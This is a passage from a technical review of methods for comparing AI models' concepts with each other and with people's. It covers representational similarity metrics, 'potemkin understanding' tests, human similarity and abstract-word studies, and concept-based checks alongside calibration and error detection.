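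The weak alignment between Llama and Qwen does not necessarily contradict the finding of 24 shared features out of 32, because the two methods test different things. An adapter can change the geometry of a model's space before the comparison, while CBA compares the groupings as they are. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) makes the related point that alignment methods differ in which transformations they ignore, while dictionary methods assume that each input contains only a few concepts.

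### Whether models converge on one representation

If capable models all ended up with the same representation, checks between models would become largely unnecessary. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption come from the same events in the world, so a vision model and a language model that each learn enough about those events should represent them alike.

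They measured this by comparing neighbours. For each of n inputs, a program finds the k closest other inputs in each model's space, and then computes

neighbour overlap = average over inputs of (number of neighbours in common) / k

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar neighbourhoods. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models, although the two kinds had been trained separately.

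The overlap was still small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, with k = 10 on the original 1,024 picture-caption pairs. On average, the two models shared 1.35 of the ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 of the ten expected by chance.

In a collection of only 1,024 image-caption pairs, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between vision and language models fell to 0.008. In a large collection, the vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the caption with one about the same make of car. The overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, did not drop similarly.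 The rise in vision-language overlap with language ability also levelled off for recent models.

When k was kept at 1% of the collection's size, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them. For example, two models could both have a category for cars but differ in which cars they represent as similar.

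Specht and colleagues found that how much a model used the same clusters for English and Mandarin depended on its training data, which also counts against a universal representation. They measured how much English sentences and their Mandarin translations activated the same clusters, then subtracted the overlap for mismatched sentences. The difference was 0.001 for GPT-2 (trained mostly on English), 0.024 for Llama, and about 0.04 to 0.05 for the Qwen models.

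### How the layer and the metric change the result

Neighbour overlap ignores how far apart the inputs are. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the similarities themselves. Each model produces a table K of the similarity between every pair of inputs, and after centring the tables,

CKA = (K_A · K_B) / (‖K_A‖ × ‖K_B‖)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. CKA is 1 if the tables are identical apart from scale.

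Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. First, embeddings with more dimensions have a higher CKA by chance when the number of inputs stays the same. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers, so the best score can be high by chance.

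Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and then repeats the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. With τ as a high score among the shuffled results, usually the 95th percentile,

calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

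Two later papers dispute parts of this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that convergence isn't limited to close neighbours. For each model, it connects all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length, and finds that stronger vision and language models share more links. The agreement weakens and the trend flattens when shared links must also have similar lengths.

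However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that every such tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links the models shared, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbour measure with k = 1. They also found that the calibration can remove a real trend when it uses the best pair of layers. For the LLaMA-1 language models, it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. With calibrated CKA at a fixed middle or final layer, the trend kept its original direction. They therefore treat convergence in distances as an open question.

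*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for some convergence overwhelming, but adds that similarity measures are inconsistent and that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, while trained ones had 0.612. A shared design can evidently produce a high score before the models have learned any concepts, so some of the similarity between trained models may have little to do with learning. Untrained copies of the models and shuffled inputs are therefore useful baselines.

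The choice of metric also affects what researchers see inside a single model. Specht and colleagues found that the usual linear form of CKA showed two large blocks of similar layers in Qwen3-8B and almost nothing else, while CBA showed finer divisions within those blocks. All four metrics they tested almost always matched a layer with one of its immediate neighbours, so passing that check did not show that a metric could detect small differences. A developer comparing two models should choose the metric and the layers before looking at the results, then check whether other reasonable choices give the same answer.

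### Rating reliability by shared neighbours

Researchers at MIT and their colleagues use shared neighbours to rate how far a model's representation of a particular input can be trusted (Park, Julistiono and colleagues, 2023, *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*). They call the representation reliable if classifiers built on it tend to get that input right across many tasks, and their method estimates this without knowing the tasks. The method could help when privacy rules prevent access to a hospital's data, according to MIT News' *How to assess a general-purpose AI model’s reliability before it’s deployed*.

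Comparing the embeddings directly doesn't work, since separately trained models can give an image completely different vectors that lead to identical predictions. The method instead takes a set of reference images and finds the k closest to the test image in each model. Apart from a constant factor,

neighbourhood consistency = average over pairs of models of (neighbours in common) / (neighbours in either set)

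If one model places a picture of a fox among dogs and another places it among cats, the consistency is low. A method that only measures the distance to the nearest reference image would miss this, because the picture is close to some reference image in both models.

Park and colleagues prove that one stable neighbour is enough to limit disagreement. Suppose a reference image stays within a distance ε of the test image in every model, and the classifiers' outputs change by at most L times the distance between embeddings. Then

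variance of the predictions ≤ (√2 L ε + σ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the models' predictions for the reference image. If L is 1, ε is 0.1 and σ is 0.05, the standard deviation for the test image is at most 0.19. In practice nobody knows which reference images have a small σ, so the method counts shared neighbours in the hope that at least one of them does.

The experiments used image encoders, which turn pictures into embeddings. For each of three training methods, the researchers trained ten copies of an encoder from different random starting points and compared each test image's 100 nearest neighbours among 5,000 reference images across the copies. They checked whether the consistency of these neighbours ranked test images in the same order as the accuracy of later classifiers, measured by the Brier score. Kendall's tau was between 0.17 and 0.37, so the method ordered about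 59% to 68% of pairs of images correctly. It beat the alternatives in 11 of 12 settings. The variance of the raw embeddings had a tau between −0.19 and 0.11, which fits the argument that raw embeddings from different networks aren't comparable.

These correlations are modest, and they were weaker (tau between 0.01 and 0.16) when the later tasks used a different set of images from the original training. Performance was best when the number of neighbours, k, was around 2% of the number of reference images, because a smaller set may contain no reliable neighbour and a larger one includes images that are too far away.

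Training ten foundation models is too expensive for most developers, so Park and colleagues' newer version makes the copies by adding random noise to one model's weights. Too little noise leaves every neighbourhood unchanged and too much makes the neighbourhoods random, so the program uses the amount that gives the widest spread of scores. On images like those in the training set, tau was between 0.12 and 0.32, slightly lower than with separately trained models.

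Either way, the copies share a design and training data, so they can make the same grouping mistake and still have perfectly matching neighbourhoods. The theorem limits only how much their predictions differ.

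## Checking whether a model's concepts match people's

Two models can share a concept that no person uses, so developers also have to compare models with people. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that AI systems need to share people's concepts before they can share people's values. For example, a car can apply the value "do not hit pedestrians" only to whatever its software counts as a pedestrian. They cite a self-driving Uber that killed someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The system had no concept of crossing there, so giving more weight to pedestrians' safety would not have fixed the problem.

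Correct use of a word is weak evidence of a shared concept. Rane and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", and pointing at more rabbits won't show which meaning is right. People can usually rule out the stranger readings because they have similar bodies and experiences, but there is less reason to assume that a language model can.

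Rane and colleagues propose that a model should share a concept about as well as people can reasonably expect of one another. The concepts don't have to be identical, since two people can understand each other even if one thinks of a red apple and the other of a green one. People differ more over love or democracy. The paper doesn't measure how far any model falls short, but other researchers have tried to by testing how models use concepts, how they relate concepts to each other, and what the named concepts inside some models respond to.

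### Keystones and potemkins

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume the pupil can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this inference works for people but may fail for language models.

They represent each way of understanding a concept as a function f that marks every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct function is f*, and F is the set of functions that people actually hold. F is small because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. A keystone is a minimal set S of questions such that

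if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, and others accept any three-line poem. Both groups would accept a 5-8-5 poem, so anyone who rejects it must have the right concept, which makes this poem a keystone. A language model might reject the 5-8-5 poem but accept a 4-6-4 poem, and no person in the example would do both. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages, and they call each case the model gets wrong a potemkin.

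In their main experiment the keystone was a definition. Seven language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave the models three kinds of task:

- **Classifying:** decide whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
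- **Generating:** write an example that also meets extra conditions, such as a theme or a particular word.
- **Editing:** change or complete an example so that it does, or does not, fall under the concept.

The potemkin rate measures how often a model misapplies a concept it has defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. A model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no classifications right, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 mean chance. The models therefore got about 27% of the classifications wrong, compared with 40% of the other tasks.

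Undoing the doubling and averaging over the seven models gives these error rates for each subject:

| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were worst at generating examples in game theory and best at generating examples of psychological biases. One game theory task was to create a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those where no player can gain without another losing). Someone who understands Pareto optimality could still make a mistake on this task, so some of the failures may come from the difficulty of constructing the table. For psychological biases, the models usually wrote examples that experts accepted, but they disagreed with experts on about a third of judgements about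 real Reddit posts.

### Contradictions within one model

A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but unusual version of it, or no stable version at all. To tell which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five true and five false examples of each concept. They then showed each example to the same model in a separate query and asked whether it was a true example of the concept. The models contradicted themselves on 11% of the examples, which is doubled to give an incoherence score of 0.22. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32% and o3-mini on fewer than 2%.

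The researchers conclude that the models' concepts are inconsistent as well as wrong. This conclusion fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself on only 2% of its own examples but misclassified about 24% of the examples in the main experiment. Most of DeepSeek-R1's errors probably have a more consistent cause, such as harder examples or a concept that differs from the labellers'. A self-consistency test can't detect a concept that a model consistently gets wrong, just as repeated sampling can't detect a confident error.

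A second procedure needs no human labels beyond an existing answer key:

1. The model answers an exam question correctly.
2. It writes five new questions that rely on the same concept.
3. It answers each new question, and also writes a slightly wrong answer.
4. In a separate query, it grades those answers.

Any grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. For example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong. Across all the models, 31% of the grades were unexpected, which the paper doubles to 0.62.

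Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and either error reveals a misunderstanding. If it approves a wrong answer, the procedure misses the error. Because of the doubling, the 0.62 does not mean that at least 62% of the answers were wrong. Some unexpected grades may also come from careless reading or a failure to write a wrong answer on request, rather than from misunderstanding the concept.

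### Objections to the potemkin results

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't show understanding even in people, and a model that defines a concept but misapplies it is making a mistake that people often make too. The post also criticises Mancoridis and colleagues for not reporting how often people fail the same tasks. They give examples of failures that they think a person who understood the concept would avoid.

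This is a serious gap, because the term "potemkin" implies a pattern of errors that people don't have. The results still support the weaker claim that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use the concept. The post's author accepts that the error rates are some evidence of poor generalisation, and guesses that people would do better.

The post also objects to the doubling, but it overcorrects by halving all three potemkin rates, when only the classification rate had been doubled. For example, Gemini 2.0 had a rate of 1.00 with a standard error of 0 for generating game theory examples, which means it failed every time, not half the time.

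Giving a correct definition may be too easy a test of whether a model has a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues examined this in a simulation that also required up to four correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept. The share of cases in which the model then got ten more classifications right rose from 0.19 to 0.40. This is a strict standard, since a model with an 85% chance of answering each of ten independent questions correctly would get them all right only 20% of the time. A few correct answers therefore don't guarantee reliable use of a concept, but the simulation doesn't show whether the remaining errors differ from people's.

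### Retests on newer models

The models in that experiment are now out of date. Two later studies apply the same idea to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), where the concept is a rule for changing coloured grids. A solver sees a few grids before and after the change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models on 400 public puzzles. Each model also took five further tests of the rule behind each puzzle: writing a program for it, judging whether five pairs of grids follow it, making a new pair, repairing a faulty pair, and working backwards from an "after" grid. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. The drop for individual models ranged from 25 to 52 percentage points.

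Part of the fall is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five independent tests 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything, comparing five different tests with one test repeated five times. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with different tests and in 20.2% with a repeated test. Without the task of making a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. On these puzzles, most of GPT-5.4's failures look like general unreliability, with little sign of a gap between stating a rule and using it.

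When a model had written a correct program but failed another test, its wrong answer contradicted its own program 79% of the time. But each test ran in a new context, so the model had to work out the rule again and may have settled on a different one. On 50 new puzzles written for the study, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. The researchers mostly used low reasoning settings, and they tested people only by checking that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle.

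In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply a rule reliably. They generated 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", and reviewed them by hand. Each task has three worked examples and ten test grids. One independent annotator picked the intended concept from the list of concepts for 97% of the tasks.

The best of eight open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. If it had been equally likely to solve every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the tasks, so it seems to have learned some rules well and many others only in part. Its accuracy also varied by concept, from 83% for "center" and 73% for "above and below" to 36% for "same or different" and 33% for "count".

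Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent the tasks internally. They took a model's activations after the third example and measured how often two tasks with the same label were closer together than two with different labels, where 50% is chance. At the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where the grouping was clearest, this was true 73% of the time when the label was the operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 64% when it was the benchmark's concept, such as "inside and outside". The model therefore seems to group tasks more by operation than by concept. This is a correlation, and the researchers haven't shown that the model relies on these groups to solve the puzzles.

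### Similarity judgements

Researchers can also compare how people and models relate many concepts at once. In a triplet test, a person sees three things, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, and picks the odd one out. A program then builds a map of people's concepts by giving each thing a vector and adjusting the vectors until things that people treat as similar are close together.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used a map built from 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. They selected 128 everyday objects and asked 77 open-weight language models about 35,000 triplets each, in the form "which of these two is more similar to the third?" They built a map from each model's answers and then rotated, scaled and shifted it to fit the human map as closely as possible. The score is

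R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain after fitting) / (total squared spread of the human map)

A score of 1 means the two maps have the same shape. The method uses only answers, so it doesn't require choosing a layer, as comparing internal representations does.

Training a model to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of how well it matched people, and raised R² by about 0.13 after accounting for other differences between the models. Larger models also matched people better, but size made no reliable difference once the researchers accounted for layer width and other features. Training on images as well as text did not help.

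The models matched people better on objects that are concrete or typical of their category, and better on inanimate things such as furniture than on animals and food. They matched people worse on words with several meanings. "Shot" may not have been among the words tested, but it has several meanings, so this result suggests the models would match people less well on it.

A human-like map of everyday objects doesn't show that a model can apply those concepts in a new case. Several open-weight models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, although GPT-5.4 is far better at difficult reasoning questions. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, also did notably well, even though it can't answer questions or follow instructions.

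### Abstract words

The match between models and people is much weaker when models describe abstract concepts in their own words. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated two psychology experiments with 21 language models. In the first, people and models listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might list a painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and creativity. A language model then sorted the properties into four categories: sensing and movement, inner states and emotion, social content, and verbal association.

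Each word gets a percentage for each of four categories. For each category, the researchers computed the correlation, across all the words, between people's percentages and a model's, then averaged the four correlations. A model scores well only if its percentages vary from word to word in the same way people's do. Suppose people give sensory properties 60% of the time for "adventure" and 20% of the time for "theory", and a model does the reverse. People and the model both average 40%, but the correlation on these two words is −1.

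The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer properties about emotions and inner states. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. Leading models from different companies were more like one another than like people, so a developer who compared a model only with another model would miss much of how it differs from people.

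The original participants in this experiment responded to German nouns, while the models got English translations, which could have reduced the match. But the second experiment, with 236 other abstract words and a different set of categories, gave nearly the same result: at most 0.33 for models and 0.91 for people. The automatic sorting doesn't explain the gap either, since the average correlation changed by only 0.014 when people instead sorted the properties from three models.

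The models did much better when the researchers named the dimensions. In a third experiment, the models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions such as colour, emotion and morality. The best correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better. Models can therefore judge how strongly a word relates to emotion, even though they mention emotion less often than people do when listing properties freely.

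The low correlations in the first two experiments may partly reflect a tendency to write definitions and related terms instead of experiences. The ratings are more relevant for a system that sorts cases into categories, because it will get an explicit question. A system that writes explanations or counsels people has to choose what to mention, so the larger gap matters for it.

Other studies also suggest that models match people more easily on concrete concepts, though not in every respect. Chlapanis and colleagues cite Pezzelle and colleagues (2021), who found that training on images brought models' representations closer to people's for concrete words but helped little with abstract ones. They also cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that language models' ratings matched people's less well on sensory and motor qualities, such as how much a word has to do with touch, than on other dimensions.

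### Named concepts inside a model

Some image classifiers include human concepts in their design. A concept bottleneck model first turns a picture into scores for named concepts, such as "grey hair" or "glasses", and then predicts a label from those scores alone:

picture → concept scores → label

A user can read the scores to see why the model assigned a label. If the model wrongly detects grey hair, the user can set the grey-hair score to 0 and see whether the label changes.

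A developer may name a score "grey hair" when the network has learned something else. During training, people mark which pictures contain grey hair, and the network learns whatever features predict those marks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test photographs show someone with grey hair, and 90 of those people have wrinkles. Of the other 900 people, 45 have wrinkles. A score that responds only to wrinkles would be right on 945 of the 1,000 photographs, but it would miss every grey-haired person without wrinkles. Rane and colleagues mention a real image classifier that learned to label pictures "wolf" when they had snow in the background.

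Corrections also become unreliable when a score measures something other than its named concept. If the "grey hair" score really measures wrinkles, the second stage has learned how wrinkles relate to the label. A user who sets the score to 0 because the hair is brown therefore tells the model that the person has no wrinkles.

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (ICML 2026) describes a way to inspect what a model's concepts mean. The method ties each concept to prototypes, which are parts of images that the model treats as evidence for the concept. For example, a user can look through the prototypes for "grey hair" and remove any that show wrinkles or background. The paper reports that these models predict labels about as well as the best concept bottleneck models.

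Prototypes are easier to check than a bare name, but they still have some of the ambiguity of Quine's rabbit example. A patch of grey hair also has a texture and a shape, and the model may be using either. A developer can test this with pictures that separate the possibilities, such as grey fur, grey wool and the same person with dyed hair. If the score stays high for wool, the model's concept is not grey hair, even though the prototypes look right.

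### Whose concept counts

People also have different concepts from each other, so the requirement that a model "matches people" is incomplete unless it specifies which people. Rane and colleagues give the example of a young child who thinks that pouring juice into a taller glass makes more juice. The child and an adult will find it hard to agree on fair shares, even if both want to be fair. Experts can differ too, as when an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist both use the word "motion" but mean different things by it.

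If two groups disagree about what a concept covers, a model can't match both perfectly. Botanists count a tomato as a fruit, but cooks usually don't. Suppose experts and lay people disagree on 15% of yes-or-no cases. On each of those cases, the model's answer must be wrong by one group's standard, so its two error rates add up to at least 15%. A model that is wrong 3% of the time by the experts' standard is wrong at least 12% of the time by the lay standard. A developer should therefore collect labels from the people who will rely on the system, rather than assume expert labels are always better.

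Disagreement within the chosen group also limits how well a model can score. In the potemkin experiment, the labels for the Reddit posts are the majority view of three psychologists. Suppose each psychologist independently gives the best answer 80% of the time. The majority is then right 90% of the time, and a fourth psychologist would agree with it on only 74% of the posts. The fourth psychologist would be marked wrong on the other 26%, and because the potemkin rate doubles the error rate, theirs would be 0.52. The seven models' rates on these posts ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. We can't tell how much of that is misunderstanding without knowing how often the experts agreed. Having another expert answer the same questions would provide a baseline.

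Studies that average many people's answers have the opposite problem, because the ceiling can be higher than any one person could reach. If r is the correlation between two individuals, the correlation between the averages of two groups of k people is

group correlation = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With 20 people in each group, a correlation of 0.97 between the group averages corresponds to a correlation (r) of only 0.62 between two individuals. One person's answers would have a correlation of about 0.77 with a group's average. If the groups in the first *Grounding Gap* experiment were about that size, 0.77 would be a fairer target for one model than 0.97, though the best model, at 0.37, would still be far below it.

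The right concept can also depend on the task and the individual user. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the user wanted bold shapes and less text. Both readings are reasonable, so more labels from other people would not show which one this user meant.

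Subramonyam and colleagues' framework breaks an interpretation down into parts, including the attributes that matter, the preferred values and the priorities among them. If a user asks for an appealing poster, the system could show that it takes "appealing" to mean colour, lettering and imagery. The user could then add the amount of text to the list, or put readability first, instead of guessing which new prompt will fix the poster. They aim only for enough agreement to do the task, which is more practical than aiming for a complete match.

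## Whether concept checks catch errors that uncertainty scores miss

Suppose a security system treats anyone in military gear as a threat, and a soldier walks past with a camera. The system labels him a threat in every sample, and a second model that learned the same bad category agrees, so neither repeated sampling nor comparing the models reveals the error. A developer could find it by collecting pictures of soldiers with cameras and civilians with guns, then checking which ones the system flags.

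This is the main argument for checking concepts separately. It assumes that misused concepts produce errors that repeat, that other models make the same errors, and that calibration can't deal with them in some other way.

### Repeated and shared errors

Errors do repeat, and reasoning makes them repeat more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the language model Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. Each version answered every problem eight times. If n of the eight answers are wrong, and n(a) of those give the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two wrong answers match is

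C = sum over wrong answers of n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / [n × (n − 1)]

Reasoning made the models' wrong answers vary less, raising the average C in all ten combinations of benchmark and model size. For the smaller model, average C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on the mathematics set MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. However, reasoning also reduced by a factor of 2.7 the number of problems that the models mostly got wrong.

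The evidence that other models share these errors is weaker. Models often choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice tests, but Tan and colleagues used open questions. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B repeatedly gave that answer only 9.6% of the time.

Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a detector. It passes the first model's answer through a second model, uses a separate probe to read each model's internal state, and takes a weighted average of the two probes' outputs. They trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on another. On errors that the first model repeated in every sample, its probe alone had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88, and semantic entropy was close to chance. The detector uses no named concepts, so a developer with labelled answers and access to both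 models' weights can catch many confident errors without a concept check.

Comparing models can also expose a misused feature. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) describes groups of three image classifiers trained on digits with a built-in shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without being part of the digit's shape. When the shortcut was strong enough, the groups' least confident predictions on unfamiliar images came from disagreement between the classifiers. Each classifier was nearly certain of its own answer, but the three disagreed almost as much as possible.

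### What calibration can absorb

The argument against a separate concept check is that good labels already account for the errors a wrong concept causes. If guards label a representative sample of alerts by what they mean by "threat", each alert about a soldier with a camera counts as an ordinary error. Suppose the system raises 1,000 alerts at 95% confidence and the guards reject 300 of them. Calibration lowers the confidence to 70% and improves the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.21, without anyone needing to know that the system had the wrong concept.

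But all 1,000 alerts still have the same score, so the guards can't tell which 300 are false. The score can separate them only if it uses information that differs between true and false alerts, such as whether the person is holding a camera.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, show how much such information can add. They use multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy within each of several overlapping groups. A program repeatedly looks for the group and confidence level where correction would help most, and replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy. In the basic version, each correction lowers the Brier score by

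share of answers affected × (old confidence − observed accuracy)²

The researchers first calibrated a score for Qwen3-8B's answers by topic. Among computer-security answers with 70% to 80% confidence, average confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%, so the score appeared well calibrated. But answers were right only 50.0% of the time when the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, and 90.6% of the time otherwise. These figures imply that about 39% of the answers were in the less accurate group. If all the answers in this confidence range had started with the same score, separating the two groups would raise the AUROC within the range from 0.5 to 0.76.

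Adding groups based on the model's reasoning to calibration by topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% on four question-answering datasets. These groups describe how the model reasoned, such as whether it revised an earlier claim, but don't directly describe concepts. The same procedure would work for a group such as "the picture shows a soldier with a camera", but someone first has to think of that group. A concept check is one way to find it.

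Misuse of a rare concept is hard to find from ordinary labels. Suppose a model misapplies a concept that comes up in 1% of cases, and its accuracy on those cases is 50 percentage points below its confidence. Lowering its confidence there to match its accuracy would reduce the overall Brier score by only 0.0025. A random sample of 1,000 labelled answers would contain about ten such cases, but a developer who suspects the problem can look for them specifically and collect 100.

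### When the labels don't cover the error

Calibration also depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones. Suppose an image classifier labels anything on a road as a land vehicle, and 98% of the road pictures in its calibration set do show land vehicles. At a port where 30% of the road pictures show ships beside the quay, its accuracy on road pictures falls to 70% while its confidence stays at 98%. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why training produces such classifiers. Once a shortcut fits most of the training examples, the loss on them flattens, and further training does little to teach the network better features.

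*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a similar problem in language models, where misleading associations in the training text produce consistent, confident errors that standard detectors miss. According to the paper, methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs can also fail when a strong shortcut is present, because the model stays confident.

Labels from the port would fix the calibration, but only after the system had been running there for a while. A developer could find the fault before deployment with a concept check, such as editing roads into pictures of ships, but would have to guess which feature the classifier misuses.

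If a judge model shares a misconception with the model it grades, its labels distort calibration and conformal thresholds in the same way. A concept check that relied on the same judge would miss the misconception too. The remedy is labels from people, which both uncertainty scores and concept checks could use.

People's labels can also depart from the intended concept. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) asked four medical coding experts to compare the diagnosis codes in a hospital dataset with the official classification. The experts found that "unspecified" codes were common, although good practice often requires asking the doctor for the exact disease. An uncertainty score calibrated on this dataset would count those codes as correct, so it would miss the fault that the concept check found. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not have revealed the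 fault either.

The argument for separate concept checks is strongest when one component reuses another's output. In Jha's example, a well-calibrated caption model should be confident in its correct caption, and the error arises only when the merging system misreads "shot". Labels for the captions wouldn't reveal this error. The developer could detect it with labels for the final threat report, but would need new ones after adding any component that might read the captions differently. There seems to be no published test of how often such errors occur or how many a concept check would prevent.

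### Adding concepts to an error detector

The most direct evidence comes from image classifiers. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, built a detector that chooses which unlabelled images people should check. It uses the same kind of map to CLIP as Mangal and colleagues to find the ten concepts closest to each image. Each concept has a failure rate:

concept failure rate = misclassified training images with the concept / all training images with the concept

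If 2,000 training images contain snow and the classifier gets 300 of them wrong, snow has a failure rate of 0.15. A logistic regression combines the ten failure rates with the classifier's outputs, an uncertainty score, and a measure of how strongly the nearest training images support the predicted label. It ranks the test images by how likely the classifier is to get them wrong.

The researchers count distinct faults instead of wrong labels. They group misclassified images with similar visual features and treat each group as one fault. The fault detection rate is

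distinct faults found / (images checked or total faults, whichever is smaller)

When people check 1% of the test images, the results are:

| Dataset | Images checked | CAFD | Best of the five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.68 (neighbouring images) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 (neighbouring images and class probabilities, tied) |
| ImageNet | 500 | 0.81 | 0.76 (class probabilities) |

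On CIFAR-10, CAFD found 75 faults in 100 images and the next best method found 68. On ImageNet, CAFD found about 405 in 500 images and the next best method found about 380. CAFD also found the most faults at the other five budgets on each dataset.

The metric rewards variety as well as accuracy. At least 75 of the 100 CIFAR-10 images that CAFD chose must have been misclassified, since each fault needs at least one. The other method may have found just as many misclassified images, with more of them showing the same faults, so the figures don't show which method caught more errors.

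These results also don't show what the concepts contributed. Most of the competing methods rely on one type of signal, while CAFD combines several and learns from the classifier's past failures, so it might have outperformed them even without the concept failure rates. To find out, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues would have to train the same regression without those rates and compare the results. They instead report the size of the regression's coefficients, which were largest for the concept and neighbour features, and say that other ways of ranking the features agreed. A large coefficient shows that the regression used a feature, but not how many faults the regression would have missed without that feature.

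Another useful control would be a probe trained directly on the classifier's embedding. The program computes the concepts from that embedding, so a probe might extract the same information without using named concepts. A high failure rate on snowy pictures doesn't mean that the classifier has a faulty concept of snow, because those pictures may be harder to classify.

The same team did separate the two signals for a different task. In *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) chose images for retraining a classifier, first by uncertainty and then by the variety of their concepts. They measured the gain in accuracy as a share of the gain from retraining on every available image. With 10% of the ImageNet images, the combined method achieved 33% of that gain, compared with 20% for uncertainty alone and 19% for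 a random start followed by concept variety. It beat both simpler versions in all 17 comparisons.

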